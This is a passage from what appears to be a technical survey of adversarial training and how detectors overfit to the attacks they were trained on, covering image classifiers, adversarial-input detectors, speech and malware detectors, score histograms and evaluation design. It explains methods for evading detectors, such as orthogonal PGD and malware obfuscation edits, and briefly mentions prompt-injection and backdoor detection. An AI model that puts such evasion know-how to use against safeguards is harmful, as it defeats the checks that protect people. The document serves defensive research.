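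| Training method | Clean error | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 24 | ℓ0, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| PGD, half clean images | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TRADES | 15.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |
| Several norms | 18.4% | 53.2% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 68.6% | 39.2% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

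CCAT had the lowest error against the three norms it had not trained on, and its clean error was only 1.8 points higher than with ordinary training. It was worse than the other adversarially trained networks against the ℓ∞ attack it had trained on, and barely helped when the attack's budget doubled. CCAT did better on SVHN, where its robust error under the doubled ℓ∞ budget was 53.1%, compared with 88.4% for PGD training.

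These figures differ from ordinary robust accuracy because a rejected image does not count as an error. An attacker who only wants the system to refuse valid inputs could still succeed. CCAT is also harder to attack thoroughly. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts. The strongest single run gave CCAT a robust error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across all runs raised it to 39.1%. For PGD training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Since extra attacks added so much to CCAT's error, its true robust error could be noticeably higher than the measured one.

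### Language models

The mismatch between training and test attacks is harder to define for language models. The methods that Zhu and Rao studied alter word vectors, while someone attacking a deployed model usually has to change the text itself. Different ways of rewriting a text also have no common measure of size, so robustness curves and sets of norms have no direct equivalent. A more suitable test is to train against some attack families and measure the error on a family left out of training, keeping the model and the underlying requests the same.

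## Adversarially trained detectors and attacks they have not seen

Like a classifier, a detector can overfit to the attack it was trained on, but how this happens depends on what it detects. Some detectors protect a classifier by flagging adversarial inputs, regardless of their content. Others flag a kind of content, such as synthetic speech or malware, which attackers alter to lower the detector's score.

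Adversarial training works much the same way for a content detector as for a classifier. Disguised malware is still malware, so the altered sample keeps its label.

The simplest training set for a detector of adversarial inputs contains clean images and copies that an attack program has altered to fool the classifier. Training on these copies is not adversarial training in the full sense, because the attack does not try to fool the detector. The detector can also succeed on this set by learning the traces of one attack procedure. For example, it could look for the uniform pixel changes of plain FGSM and miss an attack that spreads its changes unevenly.

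### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, introduced RADAR, which trains a detector on images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The classifier f stays fixed. For a clean image x with label y, the attack looks for the allowed change δ that maximises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + ℓ(g(x + δ), "adversarial"),

where g is the detector. The first term is large when the classifier is wrong, and the second is large when the detector calls the image clean. The detector then trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the next attack uses its updated weights.

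A step towards fooling the classifier may undo progress on evading the detector, and vice versa. Lapid and colleagues therefore used orthogonal PGD (OPGD), an existing attack that removes the conflicting part of each step. Suppose the classifier's loss rises fastest in the direction (3, 1) and the detector's in the direction (−1, 1). A step along (3, 1) would help fool the classifier but make the image easier to flag. OPGD moves along (2, 2) instead, which still raises the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's roughly unchanged.

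Lapid and colleagues used six convolutional networks as both classifiers and detectors, with an attack budget of 16/255. They first trained each detector for 20 epochs on clean images and ordinary PGD attacks on the classifier, then for another 20 epochs on OPGD attacks. The table shows averages over the six detectors before and after the second stage, with AUROC as a percentage. Attack success is the share of attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector when the detector has a false-positive rate of 5%.

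| Dataset | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, OPGD | Attack success, OPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 99% | 13% → 98% | 84% → 1% |
| SVHN | 100% → 100% | 0% → 99% | 98% → 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 100% → 98% | 0% → 99% | 98% → 0% |

Before the second stage, the detectors detected PGD attacks perfectly but almost always failed against OPGD. OPGD can push the AUROC to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because it keeps lowering the score until the detector rates the altered image as more normal than clean images. Reversing the detector's answers would not help, since an attacker could then aim for a typical clean score.

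There is little evidence that the second stage's apparently complete success carries over to new attacks. The only new adaptive attack in the tests was selective PGD, which at each step targets whichever network it has not yet fooled. It is closely related to OPGD and gave almost the same results. Training on OPGD also made one detector slightly worse at the easier task of detecting ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 detector's AUROC on that task fell from 100% to 95%, although it reached 100% under OPGD.

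The results at different budgets suggest that the attacks were not finding the worst case. An attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change, so a perfect attack would never become less successful as the budget grew. Yet detection generally improved at larger budgets. In a comparison with other defences, RADAR's robust accuracy under OPGD was 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031).

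Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack stopped making progress after a few steps against the retrained detectors, and took this as a sign of robustness. Gradient masking would cause the same stall. They used only gradient-based attacks on the detectors, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### A verifier that learns the original labels

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, obtained much lower detection rates with a related method. They copy a trained classifier, keep the original fixed, and train the copy, called the verifier, to give attacked images their correct labels. The detector score is one minus the verifier's probability for the class the original classifier chose. If the classifier calls an attacked dog a cat and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9.

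During training, a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

ℓ(f(x′), r) − ℓ(g(x′), y) + 0.05 × G(x′, r).

Here r is a wrong class chosen in advance, y is the correct label, f is the classifier and g is the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from y. G measures how much the classifier's internal activations differ from its "signature" for r, the pattern that clean images of that class produce. The attack is therefore designed to make the image produce activations typical of class r as well as the label r.

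A CIFAR-10 experiment tested the verifier with and without adaptive training, using PGD attacks that targeted both the classifier and the verifier. With adaptive training, the verifier had an AUROC of 81.66%, and 53.80% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also bypassed the verifier. Without it, AUROC fell to 0.98% and the bypass rate rose to 99.80%. Adaptive training therefore accounts for nearly all of the verifier's protection against these attacks.

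The main results are averages over three training runs, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 5%. Each cell gives AUROC, then the bypass rate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.1% / 57.2% | 80.8% / 56.9% | 79.9% / 51.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 79.1% / 57.5% | 80.7% / 56.8% | 79.9% / 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD | 79.2% / 57.1% | 81.2% / 56.0% | 79.9% / 51.3% |
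| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 64.5% / 95.6% | 71.5% / 94.5% | 87.9% / 37.6% |

Training used only PGD, so the other three attacks count as unseen. But Auto-PGD is a close variant of PGD, and the third attack finishes with 80 steps of PGD against both networks, so the first three rows are unsurprisingly nearly identical.

The ℓ2 attack used a norm that the verifier had not been trained on, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it also allowed larger perturbations. Images in those two datasets have 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The ℓ2 attack had a budget of 3.0, well above the length of any perturbation used in training. STL-10 photographs have 27,648 values at their usual size, and the same calculation gives a length of 5.2. The ℓ2 budget on STL-10 was smaller than this, and the ℓ2 attack was also the easiest to detect there. The failures on CIFAR-10 and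 SVHN may therefore be due as much to the larger budget as to the new norm.

The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but did not improve detection. Without them, AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 83.2%, and the bypass rate was lower, at 51.1%. Training on attacks camouflaged in one specific way evidently did not prepare the verifier for better attacks.

### Why transfer between similar attacks can mislead

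Some detectors seem to handle unseen attacks easily. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to detect attacked photographs of faces. They trained it on one gradient attack at a time and tested it on seven others. Accuracy was at least 97.5% except when the test attack was TIPIM, which is designed to disguise faces from recognition systems. The lowest accuracy, 94.47%, came from training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM.

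That accuracy figure somewhat overstates the detector's performance. Macro-F1, which weights clean and attacked images equally, was only 84.39% for the same pairing. The two measures would have been close if the classes had been the same size, so one class must have been much larger than the other.

All eight attacks in Yinghe Zhang and colleagues' tests use the classifier's gradient, and several are variants of one another. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD adds a random start to BIM. A detector that has learned the traces of one attack will probably find them in the others. None of the eight was designed to lower the detector's score.

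A second detector from Vashagh and Razavi-Far shows how much that matters. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), they measure how strongly an image matches a fixed set of text prompts in a CLIP-style model, then train a small network to recognise unusual patterns of matches. The table gives the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with one of their image encoders. The Flow attack warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

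| Attack | Detector trained on this attack | Detector trained only on PGD | Attack also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | – | 82.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 90.4% | 78.6% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 96.6% | 76.9% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, so the differences are approximate. Replacing Flow with PGD in training led to a drop of about 3 points, while letting Flow target the detector was associated with a drop of 23 points. A detector can transfer well to a quite different attack and still be vulnerable to an adaptive version of a familiar one.

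An ordinary held-out attack alters an image without using the detector's score, so testing seven such attacks checks only seven altered versions of each image. An adaptive attack searches the allowed changes for one that fools the classifier and has the lowest possible detector score. High scores on the seven tested versions don't limit how low that score can be.

Even an attack that isn't designed to evade the detector can behave very differently if its objective changes. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a small classifier on synthetic two-dimensional points. PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss pushed points across the decision boundary into the other class's region, while PGD with a measure of uncertainty pushed them towards the boundary itself. A detector trained on the uncertainty attacks was 87% accurate on clean points and similar attacks, but 63%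 accurate when the attacks used cross-entropy. For a detector trained on the cross-entropy attacks, accuracy fell from 71% to 62% when the attacks used uncertainty.

Training on both objectives gave 79.8% accuracy on the uncertainty attacks and 66.3% on the cross-entropy attacks, a better compromise than training on either objective alone. However, the two attacks also had different budgets, so the example does not isolate the effect of the objective.

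### Synthetic speech

Detectors of synthetic speech can depend on sounds that people barely notice. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, found that RawNet3, a leading detector, relied heavily on high frequencies, which attackers can alter without making an audible difference. Their remedy, frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT), directs the training attack at those frequencies:

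1. Split each recording into short stretches and use a Fourier transform to find the strength (magnitude) and timing (phase) of each frequency.
2. In two PGD steps, alter only the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz to make the detector wrong.
3. Convert the result back into a sound wave.
4. Train on the original and altered recordings, giving the loss on the altered ones a weight of 0.1.

With ordinary data augmentation alone, the detector recognised 66.1% of fake recordings under a two-step attack made directly on the sound wave. Adding adversarial training with wave attacks reduced this to 12.4%. Zirui Zhang and colleagues suggest that these training attacks disrupt too many of the features that separate real speech from fake.

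F-SAT did much better, but its accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the test attack. The main results use two attack steps, which can cover only 80% of the budget at the chosen step size when starting from an unaltered recording. The appendix also reports results for five steps. Without any attack, F-SAT scored 97.5% on real speech and 96.4% on fake speech. Each cell below gives accuracy on real speech, then on fake speech.

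| Test attack | F-SAT, two steps | F-SAT, five steps | Augmentation only, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes, 4–8 kHz | 96.7% / 94.6% | 96.2% / 93.4% | 35.4% / 36.3% |
| Magnitudes, 0–8 kHz | 87.0% / 86.3% | 63.8% / 69.4% | 7.5% / 14.9% |
| Sound wave | 90.2% / 88.0% | 66.7% / 80.9% | 34.4% / 42.4% |

Adding three steps to the two-step attack made little difference in the frequency band that F-SAT attacked during training, but it did much more damage when the attack could change lower frequencies or the waveform itself. F-SAT still gave considerable protection against both of these attacks, so some robustness transferred, though less than one would conclude from the two-step results.

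Training against the full range from 0 to 8 kHz reduced accuracy on unattacked fake speech to 81.8%. Training against an attack on high-frequency phase also substantially reduced accuracy on unattacked recordings. Zirui Zhang and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to artefacts of the phase changes, but they did not test this directly.

The paper's score histograms are for RawNet3 without robust training, so they don't show what F-SAT does to the scores. They compare RawNet3's scores for original, corrupted and attacked fake recordings, and for fakes from the new dataset. The scores shift markedly between these groups, which is evidence that an ordinary detector generalises poorly.

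### Malware and malicious packages

A malicious app must still run and do its damage after an attack, so attackers edit the program instead of making small numerical changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to study how this constraint affects adversarial training. They tested the detectors with two realistic attacks: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none.

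One neural network trained on PK-Greedy reached a robust accuracy of 63.6% against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. These figures include only the robustness gained from adversarial training. Training the same kind of network on JSMA, a simpler attack, gave 59.3% and 48.4%. In this case, training on JSMA gave much broader protection even though it is less realistic, since it alters the detector's numerical inputs without checking that a working app could produce them.

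The opposite can happen with other features. The network above used DREBIN features, a very long list of yes-or-no properties, most of them absent from any one app. Robustness transferred better with RAMDA, a shorter, denser set. A linear detector trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy with RAMDA, compared with 0.5% with DREBIN.

To explain the difference, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the test attacks. In several cases of good transfer, the two sets of frequently changed features overlapped. A plausible mechanism is that training on one attack protects the features it changes, which helps against another attack only if that attack needs to change the same features.

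Small differences in these results may be noise. For large studies, Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds instead of repeating each run. One decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% with a training budget of 50 feature changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60, a swing that is hard to explain by the budget. The difference between 63.6% and 0.3% is too large to dismiss as noise.

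EvadeDroid was often a stronger attack than PK-Greedy, even though it uses no knowledge of the detector, because it can edit programs in ways that PK-Greedy cannot. An attack with full knowledge of the detector is therefore not necessarily the worst case, and tests of malware detectors need to include a variety of program edits as well as attackers with different levels of knowledge.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Its attacks disguise the code by encoding or splitting suspicious strings, renaming functions, inserting useless code and rewriting commands in unusual ways. An optimiser tries combinations of these edits and keeps those that lower the detector's score.

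At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector's recall was 95.27% on ordinary malicious packages and 24.30% on disguised ones. After adversarial training, recall on disguised packages rose to 86.81%. This test was adaptive because the optimiser attacked the retrained detector afresh, but the optimiser used the same kinds of edit as in training. The detector's inputs also included counts of those edits. The result demonstrates robustness to new combinations of known edits, but a new kind of edit could evade the detector more often.

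Montaruli and colleagues then ran the detectors on 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI over 80 days, 354 of them malicious. At nearly the same false-positive rate, the original detector found 242 malicious releases and the adversarially trained one found 246. The adversarially trained detector found six more disguised releases (65 against 59) but two fewer plain ones (181 against 183). They suggest that it may have overfitted to disguised code.

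Two packages are far too few to establish this. Varying the number of adversarial packages in the training set gives stronger evidence. The best detector, trained with 20% of them, found 246 malicious releases. Training with all of them lowered that to 146, well below the original detector's 242.

The 20% setting was also chosen using these same 80 days of data, and all nine other settings did worse than no adversarial training. The advantage of four packages could therefore have been luck. But the adversarially trained detector kept its advantage on a later sample of 91,949 releases, where it found 153 of 216 malicious releases and the original found 147. After both had also trained on the first live sample, they found 180 and 167 respectively.

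### A test for unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

A sound test has to measure a detector's performance against both unfamiliar attacks and attackers who know the detector, because it can do well against one and poorly against the other. The following design covers both.

1. **Split the data and the attack families before training.** Put every altered version of an input in the same split as the original. Group attacks by how they work, so that FGSM, BIM, PGD and Auto-PGD form one family. Attacks that bend images or use no gradients belong in others. For malware, group them by the kind of program edit.
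2. **Keep the held-out families out of every decision.** Researchers should not use them to choose the checkpoint, the amount of adversarial data or the detector's features. A separate validation family can serve for these choices.
3. **Fix the threshold on benign data.** Set it on benign inputs that played no part in training, then measure the false-positive rate on fresh ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this for the verifier and got rates between 5.1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%. The calibration set must be large enough. With 1,000 benign inputs, a 1% rate rests on only ten of them, and chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.
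4. **Run the held-out attacks without changing the detector.** Also test a detector with the same architecture and no adversarial training, to find out how much of the robustness was there already.
5. **Attack the finished detector adaptively.** Include its score in the attack's objective, and use methods with and without gradients. Increase the number of steps until the results stop changing, and check that a larger budget never makes the attack less successful. If it does, the attack needs improvement.
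6. **Report each attack separately.** Give the budget, the recall at the fixed threshold and the attack's success rate. For a detector that guards a classifier, count only inputs that fool the classifier. For a content detector, check that altered malware still works or that altered speech still sounds convincing.

An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them. Granese and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure, in which an input counts as detected only if the detector catches every successful attack on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on the same 100 images, and the detector catches 80 altered images from each attack. Average recall is 80%. If the detector misses the same 20 images both times, the stricter measure is also 80%. If it misses a different 20 each time, the stricter measure is 60%, because an attacker who can try both attacks would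 succeed on 40 images instead of 20.

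## Several peaks in a detector's scores

A detector that has overfitted to its training attack should give that attack high scores and unfamiliar attacks lower ones. If the difference is large enough, a histogram of the scores for all attacked inputs will have two peaks, one far from the benign scores and one close to them. Several peaks are therefore a plausible symptom of overfitting. But no published study seems to name or test this symptom, so the diagnosis is an inference from how detectors score unfamiliar attacks.

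Some unfamiliar attacks get scores in the same range as benign images. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) trained four small detectors on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, with a different attack loss for each detector. One detector caught none of the images from a PGD attack that used another loss and an ℓ1 budget.

Other detectors, such as the CLIP-based one that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained only on PGD, detect unfamiliar attacks much better. Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*. Their score histograms changed little when they left one attack out of training.

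### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores for benign inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the attack used in training have the same spread around a mean of 6, and scores for a new attack have the same spread around a mean of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attacked inputs | Mean score | Recall | AUROC |
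|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack | 6 | almost 100% | almost 1.00 |
| New attack | 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| Both, equally common | 3.5 | 55% | 0.88 |

The pooled recall of 55% doesn't match the recall on either attack, and it depends on the proportion of each attack in the test set. If the trained attack made up 90% of the test set, pooled recall would be 91%, although the detector would still miss 91% of the new attacks. Lowering the threshold is impractical because the detector would have to flag 61% of benign inputs to catch 90% of the new attacks.

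Summarising the attack scores by their mean and standard deviation makes the detector look better than it is. Each attack's mean is 2.5 from the overall mean, so the combined variance is 1 + 2.5² = 7.25 and the standard deviation is 2.69. A normal curve with this overall mean and standard deviation puts 67% of attack scores above the threshold, 12 percentage points more than the true figure.

A histogram of all inputs, benign and attacked, can be just as misleading. If half the inputs are benign, their scores merge with those of the new attack into one peak near 0.3, and the other peak is at 6. Without labels, the histogram looks as if it came from a detector that separates benign inputs from attacks almost perfectly.

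### When two groups produce two peaks

The two attacks in the example are five standard deviations apart, so their peaks are obvious. The peaks of closer groups can merge into one. Two equally large groups with normal scores and the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations.

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. Halfway between the two means, the slopes of the curves cancel. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards at the halfway point, so their sum has a dip there. If the means are closer, both curves bend downwards and the sum has its only peak there.

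The dip between the two peaks starts shallow and deepens as the means move apart. It is about 9% below the peaks when the means are 2.4 standard deviations apart, and 36% below when they are 3 apart. Groups of unequal size need a larger separation to produce two peaks. With equal standard deviations, the means must be more than 2.44 standard deviations apart for a 60/40 mix and more than 2.72 for a 70/30 mix.

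A detector can therefore overfit without producing a second peak. Suppose the trained attack has a mean score of 3 and the new one a mean score of 1.2, with everything else as before. The means differ by only 1.8, so the attack scores have one peak, but recall is 75% on the trained attack and 13% on the new one. A second peak will also be absent if the test set contains only familiar attacks.

The number of peaks in a distribution can differ from the number of groups in it, as human height shows. Men and women in their twenties in a US survey differed in average height by 5.2 inches, but their combined distribution would need a difference of about 6.1 inches to have two peaks. A 1914 photograph of 175 male students lined up by height shows two peaks, which Schilling and colleagues discuss as an example of sampling variation. Rounding can also create peaks, as in a class where implausibly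 many men reported being exactly six feet tall.

People are also more likely to see two peaks if they expect them. Patitsas, Berlin and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence That Computer Science Grades Are Not Bimodal*, showed 53 computer science teachers six histograms, all generated from a single normal distribution. Teachers who were first reminded of the common belief that grades have two peaks were more likely to call the ambiguous histograms bimodal. Someone looking for signs of overfitting in a detector's scores could easily make the same mistake.

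### Detectors of AI-generated images

One study, *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examined how adversarial training changes the distribution of a detector's outputs and found that scores merged instead of splitting. The researchers adversarially trained several detectors of AI-generated images, and most ended up close to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. For example, PGD training reduced one detector's accuracy on unattacked images from 99.89% to 50.63%. Reducing the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 1/255 did not help.

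They describe two symptoms:

- **Entangled features.** The detector's internal features for clean and attacked images overlapped, whether the images were real or fake. An ordinarily trained detector kept them well apart.
- **Nearly identical confidence scores.** The detector gave real and fake images almost the same scores, so the two distributions lay on top of each other.

The detectors did not even fit their training data, so this collapse is not overfitting. The PGD training loss stayed around 0.69, the loss from giving both classes a probability of 50%. Some runs failed differently, such as a detector trained with TRADES that kept 95.49% accuracy on clean images but averaged only 20.69% accuracy under attack.

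Ruixuan Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse in terms of mutual information, which measures how much a detector's features reveal about the correct label. If Z stands for the features of a clean image, ΔZ for the change an attack makes to them, and Y for the label, their decomposition is

I(Z + ΔZ; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z).

The left side is the information in the attacked features. The right side contains the information in the clean features and whatever the change adds once the clean features are known. These quantities can't be computed directly, but the entropy of the labels minus the cross-entropy loss estimates the information in each set of features. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the label entropy is 0.69, so a loss of 0.20 gives 0.49 and a loss of 0.69 gives zero.

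During adversarial training, the estimate for clean images stayed around zero. The same kind of network did not collapse when trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so having only two classes does not explain the collapse. Attacks also shifted the features of ordinarily trained networks more for AI-generated images than for images of dogs and cats, even at small budgets. This suggests that attacks can disrupt the clues that reveal a fake unusually easily.

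The mutual-information estimates describe the collapse but don't identify its cause, because in practice they are training losses on another scale. The estimate for the decomposition's last term is the clean loss minus the attacked loss. If these are 0.20 and 0.60, the result is −0.40, but conditional mutual information can't be negative. The decomposition fails because it treats knowing the attacked features as equivalent to knowing the clean features and the change separately.

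Their alternative, TRIM, needs no further training. It leaves an ordinary detector unchanged and corrects its answers in two steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the detector's prediction, which is low when it is certain and high when it is unsure. If the entropy is outside a preset range, assume an attack succeeded and reverse the answer. With one detector's upper limit of 0.1, a prediction of 99% "real" stands, but a prediction of 90% "real" becomes "fake".
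2. If the entropy is within the range, apply random changes such as blurring, cropping and flipping, and run the detector again. Reverse the original answer if the two predictions differ too much, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

TRIM's average accuracy on attacked images, across four detectors and six attacks, was 91.97% in one dataset and 83.96% in another. It beat the next-best defence by 33.88 points in the first and 28.91 points in the second. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 to 10 points, depending on the detector and dataset.

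Ruixuan Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to keep the entropy within the normal range. Average accuracy was between 14% and 37% with the entropy step alone, and between 58% and 91% with both steps. Neither attack was designed to survive the second step, for example by optimising over many random blurs and crops, so an attacker who knew the whole defence could probably do better.

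### Other causes of several peaks

Two peaks can appear even when all the inputs are benign. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. On a set of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, one detector scored 62.8% of prompts at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, so the upper peak consisted entirely of false alarms.

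The scale of the scores can also create peaks. Many detectors compute a raw score x and convert it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which pushes large positive scores towards 1 and large negative scores towards 0. If raw scores follow a single normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the probabilities are below 0.1 and another third above 0.9, so their histogram has two peaks even though the histogram of raw scores has one. The conversion doesn't change the order of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same, as does recall if the threshold is converted too.

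Combining detectors can add another peak. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida combine their four detectors using weights chosen for each input to maximise the mutual information between the choice of detector and the combined answer. When the detectors are all certain but disagree, the combined score is 0.5, however many are on each side. Four detectors that always answer 0 or 1 would therefore produce peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a score of 0.5 would mean only that they disagree.

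Attack strength also matters, because a small change to an input often moves the score less than a large one. *DetectX* (2021) describes a detector that monitors electrical currents in a specialised chip, and compares versions calibrated on weak, moderate and strong attacks. The version calibrated on strong attacks worked well only against strong ones, while the one calibrated on moderate attacks worked well against all three. Separate peaks for weak and strong attacks may therefore come from the attacks, the detector's calibration, or both.

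Different attack methods can produce separate groups of detector scores even without adversarial training. In the ordinary detectors that Ruixuan Zhang and colleagues studied, gradient-based attacks tended to produce very certain wrong answers. Gradient-free attacks often stopped near the decision boundary, where the detector was unsure. If entropy were the detector score, the gradient-based attacks would form a group below the clean images and the gradient-free attacks a group above them.

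Anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an input looks, can produce a pattern very similar to the proposed symptom simply because some attacks look more unusual than others. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines systems that look for attacks in records of a computer's activity. On one dataset, the best learned system gave many attack processes extreme scores, while some attack scenarios overlapped with benign activity.

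### A pooled score that hides its sources

The clearest measured example of differences between data sources comes from detectors that have no training stage, so adversarial training can't be the cause. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested several detectors on 800 real photographs and 100 fake images from each of seven generators. One method adds a little noise to an image and measures how similar a pre-trained network's features are before and after. The method treats low similarity as a sign of a fake, on the assumption that noise changes the features of fake images more.

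| Source of images | Mean similarity | AUROC against real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.947 | – |
| BigGAN | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| VQDM | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| GLIDE | 0.875 | 0.822 |
| ADM | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| Midjourney | 0.938 | 0.587 |
| Wukong | 0.953 | 0.445 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.957 | 0.408 |

The pooled AUROC was 0.692, which equals the average of the seven per-generator values because each generator contributed the same number of images. The method was very good on BigGAN and worse than guessing on Wukong and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the mediocre pooled value doesn't describe its performance on any of these three. With 100 fake images per generator, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the main differences are far too large to be noise.

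The average scores fall into rough groups, with BigGAN far from the real photographs, three generators closer and three very close. Averages alone don't show whether a histogram would have separate peaks. But someone who found such peaks in an adversarially trained detector's scores might blame the training when the cause was the mix of generators.

Zhou and Wang also checked whether file format affected the results, since the real photographs were JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs. Saving every image as a JPEG of the same quality changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.01, and the differences between generators remained. The amount of added noise mattered much more. Every generator's AUROC was above 0.5 at a fifth of the original noise level, but six of the seven were below 0.5 at six times the original level.

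Zhou and Wang recommend reporting results for each generator and checking that the score points in the right direction for each one. Averaging all four detector scores they tested did not solve the problem. The average had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.835 for the best single score, partly because some scores pointed the wrong way for some generators.

### How to check what the peaks mean

Recall on a held-out attack measures the failure directly, whether or not the histogram of scores has several peaks. The following checks help explain why the peaks appear.

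1. **Colour the scores by attack and source.** Plot raw scores where possible, and keep benign inputs separate. Label every input with its attack family, attack strength, data source and file format before looking at the histogram. If the peaks match data sources and each source has a mix of attacks, the sources are the likelier cause. If every new attack comes from a new source, the test can't separate the two explanations.

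2. **Test for more than one peak.** Change the width and position of the histogram's bars to see whether the peaks persist. Hartigan's dip test then measures how far the scores are from the closest single-peaked distribution. Patitsas and colleagues applied it to 323 of 778 sets of course grades, having ruled out the others by their shape, and found several peaks in 45, or 5.8% of the total. On simulated normal data with 100 values per sample, the test wrongly found several peaks in at most 1.3% of samples. With very large samples, it can detect a dip too small to matter, so the size of the dip is worth reporting too.

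3. **Compare checkpoints.** Reset the threshold at each checkpoint using benign inputs, and measure all scores in benign standard deviations so that a change of scale doesn't look like progress. Suppose that early in training the trained attack has a mean of 3 and a held-out attack a mean of 2, and that by the end the means are 6 and 1, as in the worked example. Recall on the held-out attack falls from 37% to 9%, but pooled recall barely changes, from 56% to 55%. A second peak that forms as recall on the held-out attack falls is much better evidence of overfitting than one that was there from the start. If the peaks also appear in the scores of a detector without adversarial training, they need another explanation.

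4. **Separate new inputs from new attacks.** The final report of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* (2026), a US programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, distinguishes detectors that memorise their training data from detectors that are too specialised for one round of the competition. The programme's evaluators tested for memorisation by running each detector on the training, test and holdout data from its own round. To test for specialisation, they used data from other rounds where the task allowed it. For an adversarially trained detector, the equivalent is to compare scores for the training inputs, new inputs under the same attack, and those same new inputs under a held-out attack. Scores that drop on new inputs even under the familiar attack point to the training examples, and scores that drop only under the held-out attack point to the training attack.

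5. **Train on the held-out attack as well.** An unfamiliar attack may get low scores because it is hard to detect, even for a detector that has seen it. To test this, train a second detector with the same architecture on that attack and evaluate it on new inputs. If its recall is high, the first detector's failure probably comes from what it trained on. If both detectors fail, the attack may simply leave too little evidence for this kind of detector to find.

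## Early stopping, weight averaging and other changes to training

The simplest protection against robust overfitting is to use an earlier checkpoint. This avoids the late fall in robustness but can't improve the best checkpoint. Other remedies change the training, for example by averaging the network's weights or softening the training labels. Some raise the best robust accuracy, and others only reduce the later decline.

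### Early stopping on a validation set

Early stopping works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the labelled training images as a validation set, and never train on them.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with PGD against the current weights and record the robust error.
3. Save the weights whenever this error reaches a new low.
4. When training ends, or once the error has been rising for many epochs, go back to the last saved weights.

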